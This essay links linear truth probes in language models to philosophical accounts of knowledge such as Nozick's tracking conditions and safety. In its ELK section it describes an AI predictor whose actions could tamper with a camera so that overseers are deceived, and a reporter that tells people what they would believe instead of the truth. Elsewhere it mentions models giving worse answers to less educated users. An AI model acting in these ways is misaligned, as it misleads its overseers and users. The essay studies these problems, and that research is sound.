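# Truth directions in language models and the philosophical conditions for knowledge

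## How a truth direction is found and why it is called knowledge

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. While it processes a sentence, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Researchers have found that, in a range of models, these numbers differ systematically between true and false sentences. If we plot each sentence as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, true sentences fall towards one end of a line, called a truth direction, and false sentences fall towards the other.

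Researchers are interested in such directions because a model's answers are an unreliable guide to the information it holds. A model sometimes outputs a falsehood because it lacks the right information, but in other cases it seems to have that information and outputs the falsehood anyway. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite the finding that assistants give more false answers when the prompt includes the biography of a less educated user, which is hard to explain by a lack of information in the model. A method that worked on the model's internal numbers might detect such cases, and people often call what it would recover the model's "knowledge", though many philosophers hold that knowledge requires more than a correct answer.

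### From a sentence to a reading

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer updates. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

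An experimenter runs pairs of true and false sentences through the model, such as "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Australia." For each sentence, the experimenter records the activations at a chosen layer for the last token, here the full stop. In models of this type, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. Repeating this for hundreds of cities gives a set of points, each labeled true or false.

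A linear probe is a small classifier that assigns one weight to each of the 4,096 numbers. Call the list of weights w and the activations for a given sentence h (after subtracting the average over the training sentences). The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get w·h, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(true) = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

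A sum of 2 gives a reading of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until the readings are near 1 for the true training sentences and near 0 for the false ones. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far along the arrow a sentence lies. Poulis and colleagues define w as the truth direction at that layer. Each layer therefore has its own truth direction, and different training sentences may well give a different one.

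A truth direction can also be found without logistic regression, by taking the difference between the average activations of true and false sentences. Other methods do not use true/false labels.

Researchers test a probe on sentences they kept out of its training. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random true sentence a higher reading than a random false one. Three true and three false test sentences make nine pairs, and if the true sentence gets the higher reading in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but gives the false sentences the higher readings. On simple city sentences, Poulis and colleagues' probes scored close to 1 from the fourth layer on.

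Small choices can distort this number. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) left off the full stop, so that the last token was the answer word itself. The AUROC then averaged 0.534 across six models at the embedding stage, before the models had computed anything. It should have been exactly 0.5, and the excess came from the identity of the words. With the full stop in place, both sentences of a pair end on the same token, so any difference between them at that token must come from something the model computed earlier and carried forward.

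A probe that scores well on unseen city sentences might be responding to how closely two names are associated in text, as "Paris" and "France" are, rather than to truth. Researchers therefore also test transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement does on another.

### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

Marks and Tegmark studied the open LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They chose simple statements that the models would very probably get right. One set places cities in countries ("The city of Baghdad is in China", false). Another gives English meanings for Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", false), and two more compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one with "larger than" and one with "smaller than". They added negations of the city and Spanish sentences, city sentences joined by "and" or "or", and three messier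 collections from earlier work. For the false city sentences, they sampled each country at the rate it appears in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

The transfer result is the one that made the idea of a general truth direction plausible. For the two larger models, probes trained only on the number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish-English statements correctly, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have next to nothing in common as subjects, so word association is a poor explanation. Size seemed to matter. In the 13-billion model the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion model they shared one. (How far transfer reaches has since come into doubt.)

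A more worrying explanation is that the probes detect probable text, which these models learn to predict. In the city sentences, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.85, but in the negated city sentences the correlation is −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model rates "France" the most probable country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 non-factual snippets that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on sets where the two diverge. Probability alone therefore does not explain the truth probes' success. Marks and Tegmark concede, however, that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed"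 or "verifiable".

None of this shows that a model uses the direction. To test that, they gave each model a prompt containing Spanish-English statements, all labelled TRUE or FALSE except the last, which the model had to label. As the model processed that last statement, they shifted its activations along the truth direction, far enough that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one, or the reverse. They then measured how much the model's verdict changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones.

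In the 13-billion-parameter model, one direction came from taking city sentences and their negations and subtracting the average activation for the false ones from the average for the true ones. On statements about Spanish vocabulary, this direction scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false, which is striking because it was derived only from sentences about cities. The direction found by logistic regression on the same city sentences scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the probe's direction.

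When the averages method is applied to snippets that are merely likely or unlikely, it gives a bad classifier of truth, yet its direction still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the interventions. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish set, but they leave the question open. Changing a verdict shows that a direction has a causal role, but it takes further evidence to show that the role is to represent truth.

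*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a program that only learns to predict text would develop a truth direction. If true statements tend to occur in text alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a model that can tell which sort of text it is in will predict the next words better. In the paper's experiments, a toy model with a single layer memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later separated true from false along a line, at which point its predictions improved. Experiments on full-sized models fit the same pattern. If this explanation is right, the direction should follow truth only as far as the training text does.

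### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of the hope that a model's knowledge can be read from its internals. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on making powerful AI safe. Latent knowledge is information a model holds internally, whether or not its answers express it.

Their running example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system, the predictor, takes a camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Human overseers look at the predicted footage, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to footage they like. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. A predictor that gets such footage right must somewhere have taken the tampering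 into account, but the overseers see only the video and cannot check whether any tampering occurred.

The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. People have to supply the labels, so the training cases are limited to those where people can be confident of what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two on the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

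| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | The diamond | Yes | No |

The two give identical answers on the training cases, so the data provide no reason to prefer one over the other. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

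A truth probe is the simplest kind of reporter. Researchers train it on statements they can check and hope it will also work on statements they can't. The probe may instead learn to detect what people would accept as true. A linear probe is much too small to simulate a person's reasoning, but a model that has learned from human writing could already have computed what people would accept, and the probe can read that result. Christiano and colleagues mention the same danger when someone searches a network for the neuron that represents the diamond and finds one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond". Marks and Tegmark also left open whether their direction represents "true" or "commonly believed".

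The 2021 report uses "knowledge" throughout but declines to define it: "We don't pretend to have a formal definition". Christiano and colleagues think human judgment can settle the clear cases, and that these are hard enough for now. They list some signs that a system knew the better answer, but don't claim that any is necessary. One is that some feature of its computation correlates robustly with the fact in question and that this correlation helps explain its good performance. Another is that its output does better in the actual world than it would in one where a different answer was right, so even this informal notion of knowledge depends on situations that did not occur.

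*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models and proposes a measurable one. Under this definition, a model knows a fact to the degree that a given scoring method ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones, a quantity closely related to the AUROC. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three open models and compared a linear probe on the activations with scores based on the models' output probabilities. The probe ranked answers better, by an average of 40% in relative terms, with a range of 14% to 57% across the models. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

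That is good evidence that activations can carry information that a model's answers don't reveal. As a definition of knowledge, though, it is weaker than it appears. It requires the ranking to hold for every paraphrase of a question, but the experiment used only one wording of each to save computing time. It also doesn't explain why the correct answer ranks first.

Some evidence suggests that readings are clearer when a model can produce the fact itself. Vicidomini found that a single direction in a small model reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could complete unaided. On 250 pairs from a harder collection, where the model completed only 32% of a sample, the AUROC was 0.792. The two collections also differ in subject matter, so the comparison is only suggestive.

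Philosophers commonly treat knowledge as belief that meets further conditions, but it is contested whether language models have beliefs at all. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes belief as an attitude to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. He distinguishes stored attitudes, which would be in a network's weights, from active ones, which would be in its activations. A probe could detect only the active ones. It is disputed whether language models have minds, and whether a system without a mind can have either kind of attitude.

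Even if the model has the belief and the reading is correct, the reading may not reveal something the model knows. The human simulator is also correct about the diamond as long as the diamond is safe, but it is disqualified because it would give the same answer if someone had taken the diamond and hacked the camera. Philosophers have proposed conditions on knowledge that address such cases, including sensitivity (if the proposition had been false, the subject would not have believed it) and safety (the subject could not easily have been wrong). A probe can be right about every sentence in its test set and meet neither condition.

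## Sensitivity, adherence and safety as conditions on knowledge

Sensitivity and safety both began as repairs to the older definition of knowledge as justified true belief. On that definition, you know that the library is open if it is open, you believe that it is, and you have good reason to believe it. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses.

Defining knowledge as justified true belief doesn't exclude every kind of luck. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock showing noon and correctly concludes that it is noon, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Clocks are normally reliable, so the belief is justified as well as true, but we wouldn't say the person knows the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases with the same structure, and most philosophers took them to refute the definition. In a later version, two people are in my office, and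 I have plenty of evidence that a particular one of them owns a Ford. That person no longer does, but the other, a stranger to me, happens to own one. My belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and justified, yet I don't know it.

Some philosophers responded by looking for a stronger kind of justification. Others, notably Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, asked what the person would have believed if things had been different.

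### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text first published in 1981, gives four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

1. *Truth:* p is true.
2. *Belief:* S believes p.
3. *Sensitivity:* if p were false, S would not believe it.
4. *Adherence:* if p were true, S would believe it.

A belief "tracks" the truth if it meets all four conditions. Sensitivity and adherence are counterfactuals, statements about what would be true if something else were true. Nozick explains them with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Of the worlds where p is false, only those most like the actual world matter for sensitivity. The belief is sensitive if S doesn't believe p in any of them. In the office case, the nearest worlds with no Ford owner in the room are ones where the stranger doesn't own a Ford or isn't there. I would still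 believe that someone in the room owned one, so my belief is insensitive. The belief about the time is also insensitive, because the stopped clock would still have shown noon at five past.

Adherence is harder to state. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, the actual world is the one closest to itself, so "if p were true, S would believe p" holds automatically whenever S truly believes p. Nozick therefore reads it as requiring S to believe p throughout the nearby worlds in which p is true. This excludes some cases that sensitivity allows. In one, scientists keep a man in a tank and stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. His belief is sensitive, since he wouldn't have it if he weren't there. But the scientists could just as easily have given him some other belief, and he would then have been in the tank without believing it. Nozick applies adherence in the same way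 to a case from Gilbert Harman, in which a newspaper correctly reports a dictator's death, all the country's media then falsely deny it, and one reader happens to miss the denials.

Adams, Barker and Clarke (2017) defend tracking in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, but they regard adherence as a valuable feature of some knowledge rather than a requirement for it.

Nozick also had to revise both counterfactuals to deal with a grandmother. She sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, he would have stayed away and the family would have told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Her belief fails sensitivity, but surely she knows he is well, having just looked at him. Nozick's solution is to hold fixed the method M by which she forms the belief:

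- *Sensitivity:* if p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not come to believe p through M.
- *Adherence:* if p were true and S used M to settle whether p, S would come to believe p through M.

If the boy were ill and she settled the question by looking, she would see that he was ill. The family's lies belong to a different method and no longer count. (How broadly to describe a method is a problem in its own right.)

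### Safety

The safety condition is based on the idea that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the versions of the condition held by its three main defenders.

Ernest Sosa's 1999 version of safety is a counterfactual: "If S were to believe P, P would be true." He reads it as requiring that P be true in every close world where S believes P by the same method. If P is false in even one of those worlds, the actual belief is unsafe.

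Timothy Williamson writes, "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". He also allows no error in any close case, but he counts more things as errors, including false beliefs in similar propositions reached by similar methods. Williamson doesn't offer this as a definition of knowledge. He thinks that whether a case is similar enough to count depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, so we can't work out whether a belief is safe first and then use that to decide whether it is knowledge.

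Duncan Pritchard derives safety from an account of luck. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide range of nearby worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. Luck comes in degrees: you are luckier when a sniper's bullet misses you by a centimetre than by a metre. So Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all the very close worlds where S forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones. The belief based on the stopped clock fails all three versions, because the person could easily have looked a minute earlier and been wrong.

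Sensitivity and safety are different conditions, although each has the form of the other's contrapositive. Sensitivity has the form "if p were false, S would not believe p", and safety has the form "if S believed p, p would be true". An ordinary "if A then B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B then not A", but a counterfactual is not. In David Lewis's example, Olga attends a party that Boris misses. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he might have gone because she wasn't there.

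A belief can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other because they concern different worlds. Sensitivity depends on the nearest worlds where p is false, however far they are from the actual world, while safety depends on the worlds within a fixed neighbourhood of the actual world, whether or not p is false in any of them.

My belief that I am not a brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences, is safe but insensitive. It is safe because, if I live in the sort of world I think I do, no nearby world contains brains in vats, so I couldn't easily have been wrong. It is insensitive because in the nearest world where I am a brain in a vat, however distant, I still believe that I'm not.

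The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a sensitive but unsafe belief with an example from Alvin Goldman. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show the correct reading of 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive on Nozick's first formulation, but not on his revised one, which considers only worlds where she uses the thermometer to settle the question. A better example is a thermometer that is accurate up to 39°C but shows 38°C for anything higher. If Mary's temperature were not 38°C, it would most likely be a little above or below, and she would read it correctly, so her belief is sensitive. But it is unsafe, because she could easily have had a fever of 39.5°C and falsely believed it was 38°C. This example works only if sensitivity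 covers just the very nearest worlds where her temperature is not 38°C. If it also covers worlds slightly further out, Mary's belief fails both conditions.

### Closure and the red barn

Nozick's account violates closure, the seemingly obvious principle that if you know one thing, know that it entails another, and infer the second from the first, then you also know the second.

In Nozick's own example, he is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. If that were false, he would be standing, or asleep, or in a nearby town, and he wouldn't believe he was sitting there, so he counts as knowing it. The same fact entails that he is not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulates his brain to make him think he is in Jerusalem. But he doesn't count as knowing this, because if he were in the tank, he would still believe he wasn't. Nozick accepts the result and even considers it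 a strength, because it lets him agree with the sceptic that we can't know we aren't in a tank, while denying that this threatens what we know about chairs and cities.

Many philosophers think a theory with this consequence must be wrong. Dretske, who had rejected closure earlier, replied that he did so because its failure followed from a plausible view of evidence, not to escape scepticism. On that view, your reasons for believing something aren't good enough for knowledge if you might have them even though it was false.

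Adams and colleagues try to keep both sensitivity and closure by applying sensitivity to a person's reasons rather than to the belief itself. On their account, S knows p if p is true, S believes p on the basis of reasons R, and R would not obtain if p were false. Suppose a boy at the zoo sees a zebra and infers that the animal isn't a zonkey, a zebra-donkey cross that he couldn't tell from a zebra. His reason is the fact that the animal is a zebra, which would not obtain if it were a zonkey, so he knows it isn't one. This preserves closure, but it has a serious drawback, because he might have believed exactly the same things if the animal had been a zonkey. Adams and colleagues say that the boy still lacks "contrastive" knowledge that it is a zebra rather than a zonkey. But this lack seems to be the same failure that sensitivity was supposed to detect.

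Saul Kripke found a failure of closure that doesn't involve brains in tanks. It builds on a well-known case in which Henry drives through a region full of papier-mâché barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. Many people think that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. The sensitivity condition gives this result, because if the barn hadn't been there, there might have been a façade that fooled him. Kripke adds that the real barn is red and that nobody can make a red façade. Henry's belief that there is a red barn is now sensitive, because no façade would have looked red to him. But his belief that there is a barn is still insensitive, because a white façade would have fooled him. So on Nozick's conditions, Henry could know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn.

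Defenders of sensitivity can answer that Henry forms both beliefs by the same method, from the look of a red barn, and that he would not have seen that look if no barn had been there. This answer works well if we test his reasons for sensitivity, as Adams and colleagues do, but less well if we hold a narrowly described method fixed. Barrington shows why in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, using the grandmother case. Suppose her method is "watching the boy zip around". We then have to consider worlds where he is ill but zips around anyway, and in those she would think he was well. If the description of the method includes all the evidence, holding the method fixed keeps the evidence the same even when the facts change, so no belief based on it is sensitive.

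Sosa and other defenders of safety regard closure as one of the main advantages of their view. If I safely believe that I have hands, there are no nearby worlds in which I am a handless brain in a vat, so my belief that I'm not one is also safe. The red barn case is harder for them. If Henry's method is looking at barn-shaped things, he could easily have falsely believed that there was a barn, but not that there was a red one. Williamson can reply that Henry safely believes there is a barn when he bases that belief on his safe belief that there is a red one. This reply again relies on a narrow description of the method.

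### Predictions and lotteries

In Sosa's best-known objection to sensitivity, someone in a high-rise building drops a bag down a rubbish chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The person seems to know this. But if the bag didn't reach the basement, it would be because it had snagged on the way down, and the person would still believe that it had arrived. The belief is therefore insensitive, as are a great many ordinary predictions.

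Barrington contrasts a sensitive prediction with an insensitive one. When I see lightning nearby and expect thunder, my belief is sensitive as long as the nearest world without thunder is one without lightning. But suppose I know that a massive bomb has destroyed a whole country and conclude that my friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could have survived by standing on their head wrapped in tin foil, with a mouthful of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. A world where Frank did this is closer to ours than a world where the bomb never fell. So in the nearest world where Frank is alive, the bomb still falls and I still believe that he is dead. My belief is therefore insensitive, even though my evidence could hardly be better. The chute case works in the same way, because the bag getting snagged is a smaller change than my never having dropped it.

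A defender of sensitivity can say that we don't really know such things and only know that they are very probable. Lotteries give this reply some support. Most people agree that you can't know your ticket will lose just because the odds against it are huge, and sensitivity explains why, since you would have the same reason to think it would lose even if it were going to win. Dretske used this argument, and it would also apply to the bag. But if this reply is right, we know much less about the future than we ordinarily suppose.

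Safety gives the right answer about the bag if the bag couldn't easily have snagged in the chute, but it is difficult to get the right answer about the lottery as well. The bag may well be more likely to snag than the ticket is to win, yet we say we know about the bag and not about the ticket. A defender of safety therefore has to say that the world where the ticket wins is close and the one where the bag snags is not, so closeness can't simply be a matter of probability.

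Williamson accepts this. He argues that our everyday notion of safety isn't about low probability either. Someone who has been shot was not safe from being shot, however small the risk was. And if you are safe from being shot by each person in the world, you are safe from being shot, whereas many small risks can add up to a large one. John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio show that if safety theorists instead tie the closeness of worlds to chance, you could know each of many predictions without being able to know their conjunction. Even if each prediction is very likely to be true, there is a high chance that at least one is false, so a world where the conjunction is false would count as close.

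Cutting the link with probability also has strange results. Suppose I give the name "Lucky" to whichever lottery ticket will win. Williamson holds that I can know in advance that Lucky will win, although its chance is no better than any other ticket's. *The epistemic significance of modal factors* (Newton 2020) raises the related worry that a change in circumstances might create or destroy knowledge by moving a world nearer or further away, without making the belief any more or less likely to be true.

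### Knowledge that could easily have been error

The most direct objection to safety is a case where someone knows something but could easily have been wrong about it. Juan Comesaña published an influential example in 2005. Andy is giving a party at a house that is hard to find, so he posts Judy at a crossroads to tell guests to take the road on the left. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the road on the right. A guest who nearly came disguised as Michael arrives without the costume, asks Judy the way and believes her. He seems to know where the party is. But if he had worn the costume, Judy would have told him the same thing, and it would have been false.

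Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, argues that we should expect such cases, because other achievements that can't be due to luck can still be fragile. For example, Danny runs into a smoke-filled building to rescue a dog. The elderly couple next door, who almost never leave home, happen to be out. If they had been in, Danny would still have saved the dog and left them, which would have been wrong. Guindon holds that she still deserves credit, since she did the right thing for the right reasons. Similarly, a belief that rests on good evidence can be justified even if the person could easily have learned something that undermined the evidence. Guindon calls this modal luck, meaning luck in which possible world one is in. If knowledge is an achievement of the same kind, it should be compatible with modal luck too.

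In Guindon's example of such knowledge, a gallery owner plans to paint her red walls white and light them with red spotlights for her friend Fahim's party. The shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls as they are and the spotlights off. Fahim sees the red walls and believes that they are red. If the shop had sold her white paint, he would have seen white walls under red light and falsely believed that they were red. It is hard to deny that Fahim knows what colour the walls are.

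One defence is that Fahim would have been using a different method in the worlds where he is wrong. Williamson draws fine distinctions between methods, based on a person's surroundings as well as their mental state. For example, he holds that someone who drinks pure water and believes it is pure has a different basis for that belief from someone whose water contains an undetectable toxin. By the same reasoning, seeing red walls in ordinary light is a different method from seeing white walls in red light. If so, Fahim's belief is safe after all.

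But this defence also makes Henry's belief count as safe. If seeing red walls and seeing white walls in red light are different methods, then presumably so are seeing a barn and seeing a façade, and Henry could not easily have been wrong by the method he used. Yet the verdict that Henry doesn't know has been one of the main arguments for safety. A defender can treat the two cases differently, but needs a reason other than wanting different verdicts. This may not trouble Williamson, who thinks our judgements about knowledge help to settle which cases are close, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that safety would explain those judgements.

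It might be better to give up the verdict on Henry. Guindon notes that people disagree about him, that small changes to the story change their minds, and that in one study older people were less willing than younger ones to say that he knows. Guindon also suggests that the cases may differ because the façades actually exist in Henry's surroundings, while the white walls that would have fooled Fahim exist only in other possible worlds. But under the safety condition, both cases involve errors in close worlds, so its defenders can't use this difference without changing the condition.

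### Necessary truths

Some truths, such as 12 × 13 = 156, could not have been false. Pritchard describes a man, Mathema, who gets this answer from a calculator without knowing that it is broken and produces random numbers. He clearly doesn't know the answer, but his belief is safe, because there is no possible world in which he believes that 12 × 13 = 156 and is wrong. It is also sensitive on the standard theory, which counts any "if p were false" statement as true when p can't be false. Nozick can try to exclude such beliefs with adherence, because Mathema might easily have got a different answer and not believed the true one. Adams and colleagues want to keep sensitivity for these cases, so they use a logic in which an impossible supposition doesn't automatically make a conditional true.

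Most safety theorists who address the problem make safety global. On Pritchard's globalised version, a belief is safe only if *whatever* S came to believe in the same way in nearby worlds would be true. Williamson's version counts close propositions that S believes on a close basis. Mathema's belief that 12 × 13 is 156 fails both conditions because, although that belief couldn't easily have been false, he could easily have ended up believing that 12 × 13 is 157.

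Safety theorists must then say which other propositions count, since hardly any belief would be safe if all of them did. In an example of Sven Bernecker's, Mia asks a customer in a football bar about a match, and he correctly tells her that it was a draw. The regulars are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores. Mia seems to know that it was a draw, yet she could easily have formed a false belief about the score on the same customer's word. Safety theorists can reply that her basis was his statement that it was a draw, not his word in general. Or they can count only propositions that answer the same question, which would exclude the score but keep 157.

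In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao argues that no such choice will work and gives two cases. In one, Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6, tells his friend Roger that MI6 doesn't keep brains in vats, and Roger believes him. Novak is reliable about everything else, but he wrongly thinks that MI6 does keep them and lies to hide it. What he says happens to be true, so Roger is right by luck. Yet Roger's belief is globally safe, because keeping brains in vats is technically impossible and anything else he might have learned from Novak would have been true.

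A safety theorist could avoid the conclusion that Roger knows by also counting another belief he might easily have formed, the false belief that Novak himself believes what he said. But counting beliefs of that sort would also imply that Stella's pupils lack knowledge. Stella is a creationist schoolteacher who consults reliable sources and teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, but the school requires her to pretend that she does. Most philosophers say that the pupils know what she has taught them, even though they too could easily have formed the false belief that their teacher believes it.

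Zhao argues that bad luck and good luck cancel out in Roger's case, just as they do with the stopped clock. One might reply that Roger's belief isn't lucky, since it would be true in every nearby world, but Zhao answers that this assumes the account of luck in dispute.

Sensitivity does separate the two cases. If MI6 kept brains in vats, Novak might well tell the same lie and Roger would believe it. If humans had not evolved from *Homo erectus*, Stella's sources would presumably have given a different account, and she would have taught something else. So the dilemma is a problem for safety in particular, not for the general idea that knowledge depends on what would happen in other situations. But sensitivity, as Nozick states it, doesn't distinguish Mathema from someone who can multiply, so it can't simply replace globalised safety. Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard's Epistemology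 and Necessary Truths*, argue that Pritchard's version still fails for necessary truths, even with his added requirement that the belief come from the person's own abilities.

### Tests for luck

None of these conditions is generally accepted as part of a definition of knowledge. Sosa now favors an account based on intellectual skill, and Williamson never tried to define knowledge. But philosophers still use sensitivity and safety to ask whether a belief is true by luck, which doesn't require either condition to hold in every case of knowledge.

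Baras (2020), in *Modal Security*, examines the proposal that evidence can undermine a belief only if it gives some reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Undermining evidence casts doubt on how someone came to hold a belief, rather than indicating that the belief is false. For example, learning that your clock has stopped gives you reason to doubt that your belief about the time is sensitive or safe. The proposal matters to philosophers because it seems to counter some well-known arguments against belief in objective moral and mathematical truths.

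Even Guindon, who rejects safety as a condition on knowledge, uses nearby worlds to explain what is wrong with a lucky belief. A juror has ample evidence that a defendant is guilty, but reads tea leaves to decide what the evidence supports. She reaches the right verdict. Guindon argues that the juror was merely lucky because in very close worlds the leaves point the other way, and she concludes from the same evidence that the defendant is innocent.

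## Whether a truth direction is a belief, and whose

Sensitivity and safety are conditions on beliefs. To ask whether S would still believe p if p were false, we have to know who S is and what S believes. This is easy in the thermometer case, because Mary has the belief and the thermometer only has a reading. An experiment with a truth probe has more parts, and it isn't obvious that any of them is a believer.

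### The probe, the representation and the model

There are three candidates: the probe, the representation (the pattern in the activations that the probe responds to) and the model as a whole.

The probe is the least plausible believer, because it is an instrument like the thermometer. An overseer who consults it is in Mary's position, except that the overseer may be using the instrument to measure another belief. We can then ask whether the model's belief tracks the world, and separately whether the overseer's belief tracks what the model believes. A probe could correctly measure a belief that the model has only by luck, or incorrectly measure one that amounts to knowledge.

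Work done only by a probe can easily be credited to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the rules or a description of the board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. This seems to show that the model represents the board, but a powerful enough probe could have produced the same result even if the model had no such representation. The probe could have recovered the list of moves from the activations, learned the rules of Othello in its own training, and computed the position itself.

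The researchers tested this by editing the activations that the probes relied on. The model's predicted moves changed as they would if it were using those activations to track the board.

A linear truth probe is too simple to work out an Othello position from a list of moves, but it can still detect something that the model computes and never uses. Marks and Tegmark therefore shifted activations along their truth directions instead of relying on the accuracy of their probes.

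The representation isn't a believer, at least in the ordinary sense. My belief that the library is open may be a state of my brain, but I'm the one who believes it. So it is natural to propose that the model is the believer and the representation is its belief. Whether that is right depends on what the representation does.

### Four requirements

Decision theorists usually infer what people believe from their choices, such as which of two bets they prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this works badly for language models, which can't collect their winnings and might not value them. Because researchers can inspect and edit every number inside a model, Herrmann and Levinstein look instead for an internal mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. They propose four requirements for calling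 such a representation belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

**Accuracy** requires the readings to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a type of probe that had done well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained it on other negated sentences. Guessing would give 50%. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled questions, so they can't directly confirm readings on disputed ones, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

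To be coherent, the readings should be logically consistent and shouldn't depend on wording. A representation fails if it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false. A representation that applies to two sentences should also apply to the sentence that joins them with "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation won't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

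**Uniformity** requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work across subjects. A representation fails if it works for comparisons of numbers but not for the locations of cities. It also fails if it reverses direction between subjects, much as one did between "larger than" and "smaller than" in Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience. A model could track truth piecemeal, but researchers would then have no single representation to read for a new subject.

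Under the use condition, the model should rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. Suppose a model is told that it is raining and offered a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation seems to fail the condition. Use is hard to test because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. A model trying to deceive someone benefits from true beliefs as much as one trying to inform them.

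A representation could meet all four requirements without amounting to knowledge. The person who looks at the stopped clock has mostly true and coherent beliefs on many subjects and acts on them, but still doesn't know the time. The requirements help establish that there is a belief, but they don't settle whether it tracks the truth.

### Truth cones

There is direct evidence that some directions affect a model's answers, although it also suggests that there may be more than one such direction. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, gave five models short statements about cities, chemical symbols and types of animal, and allowed them to answer only "Yes" or "No". They then searched for directions that met three conditions:

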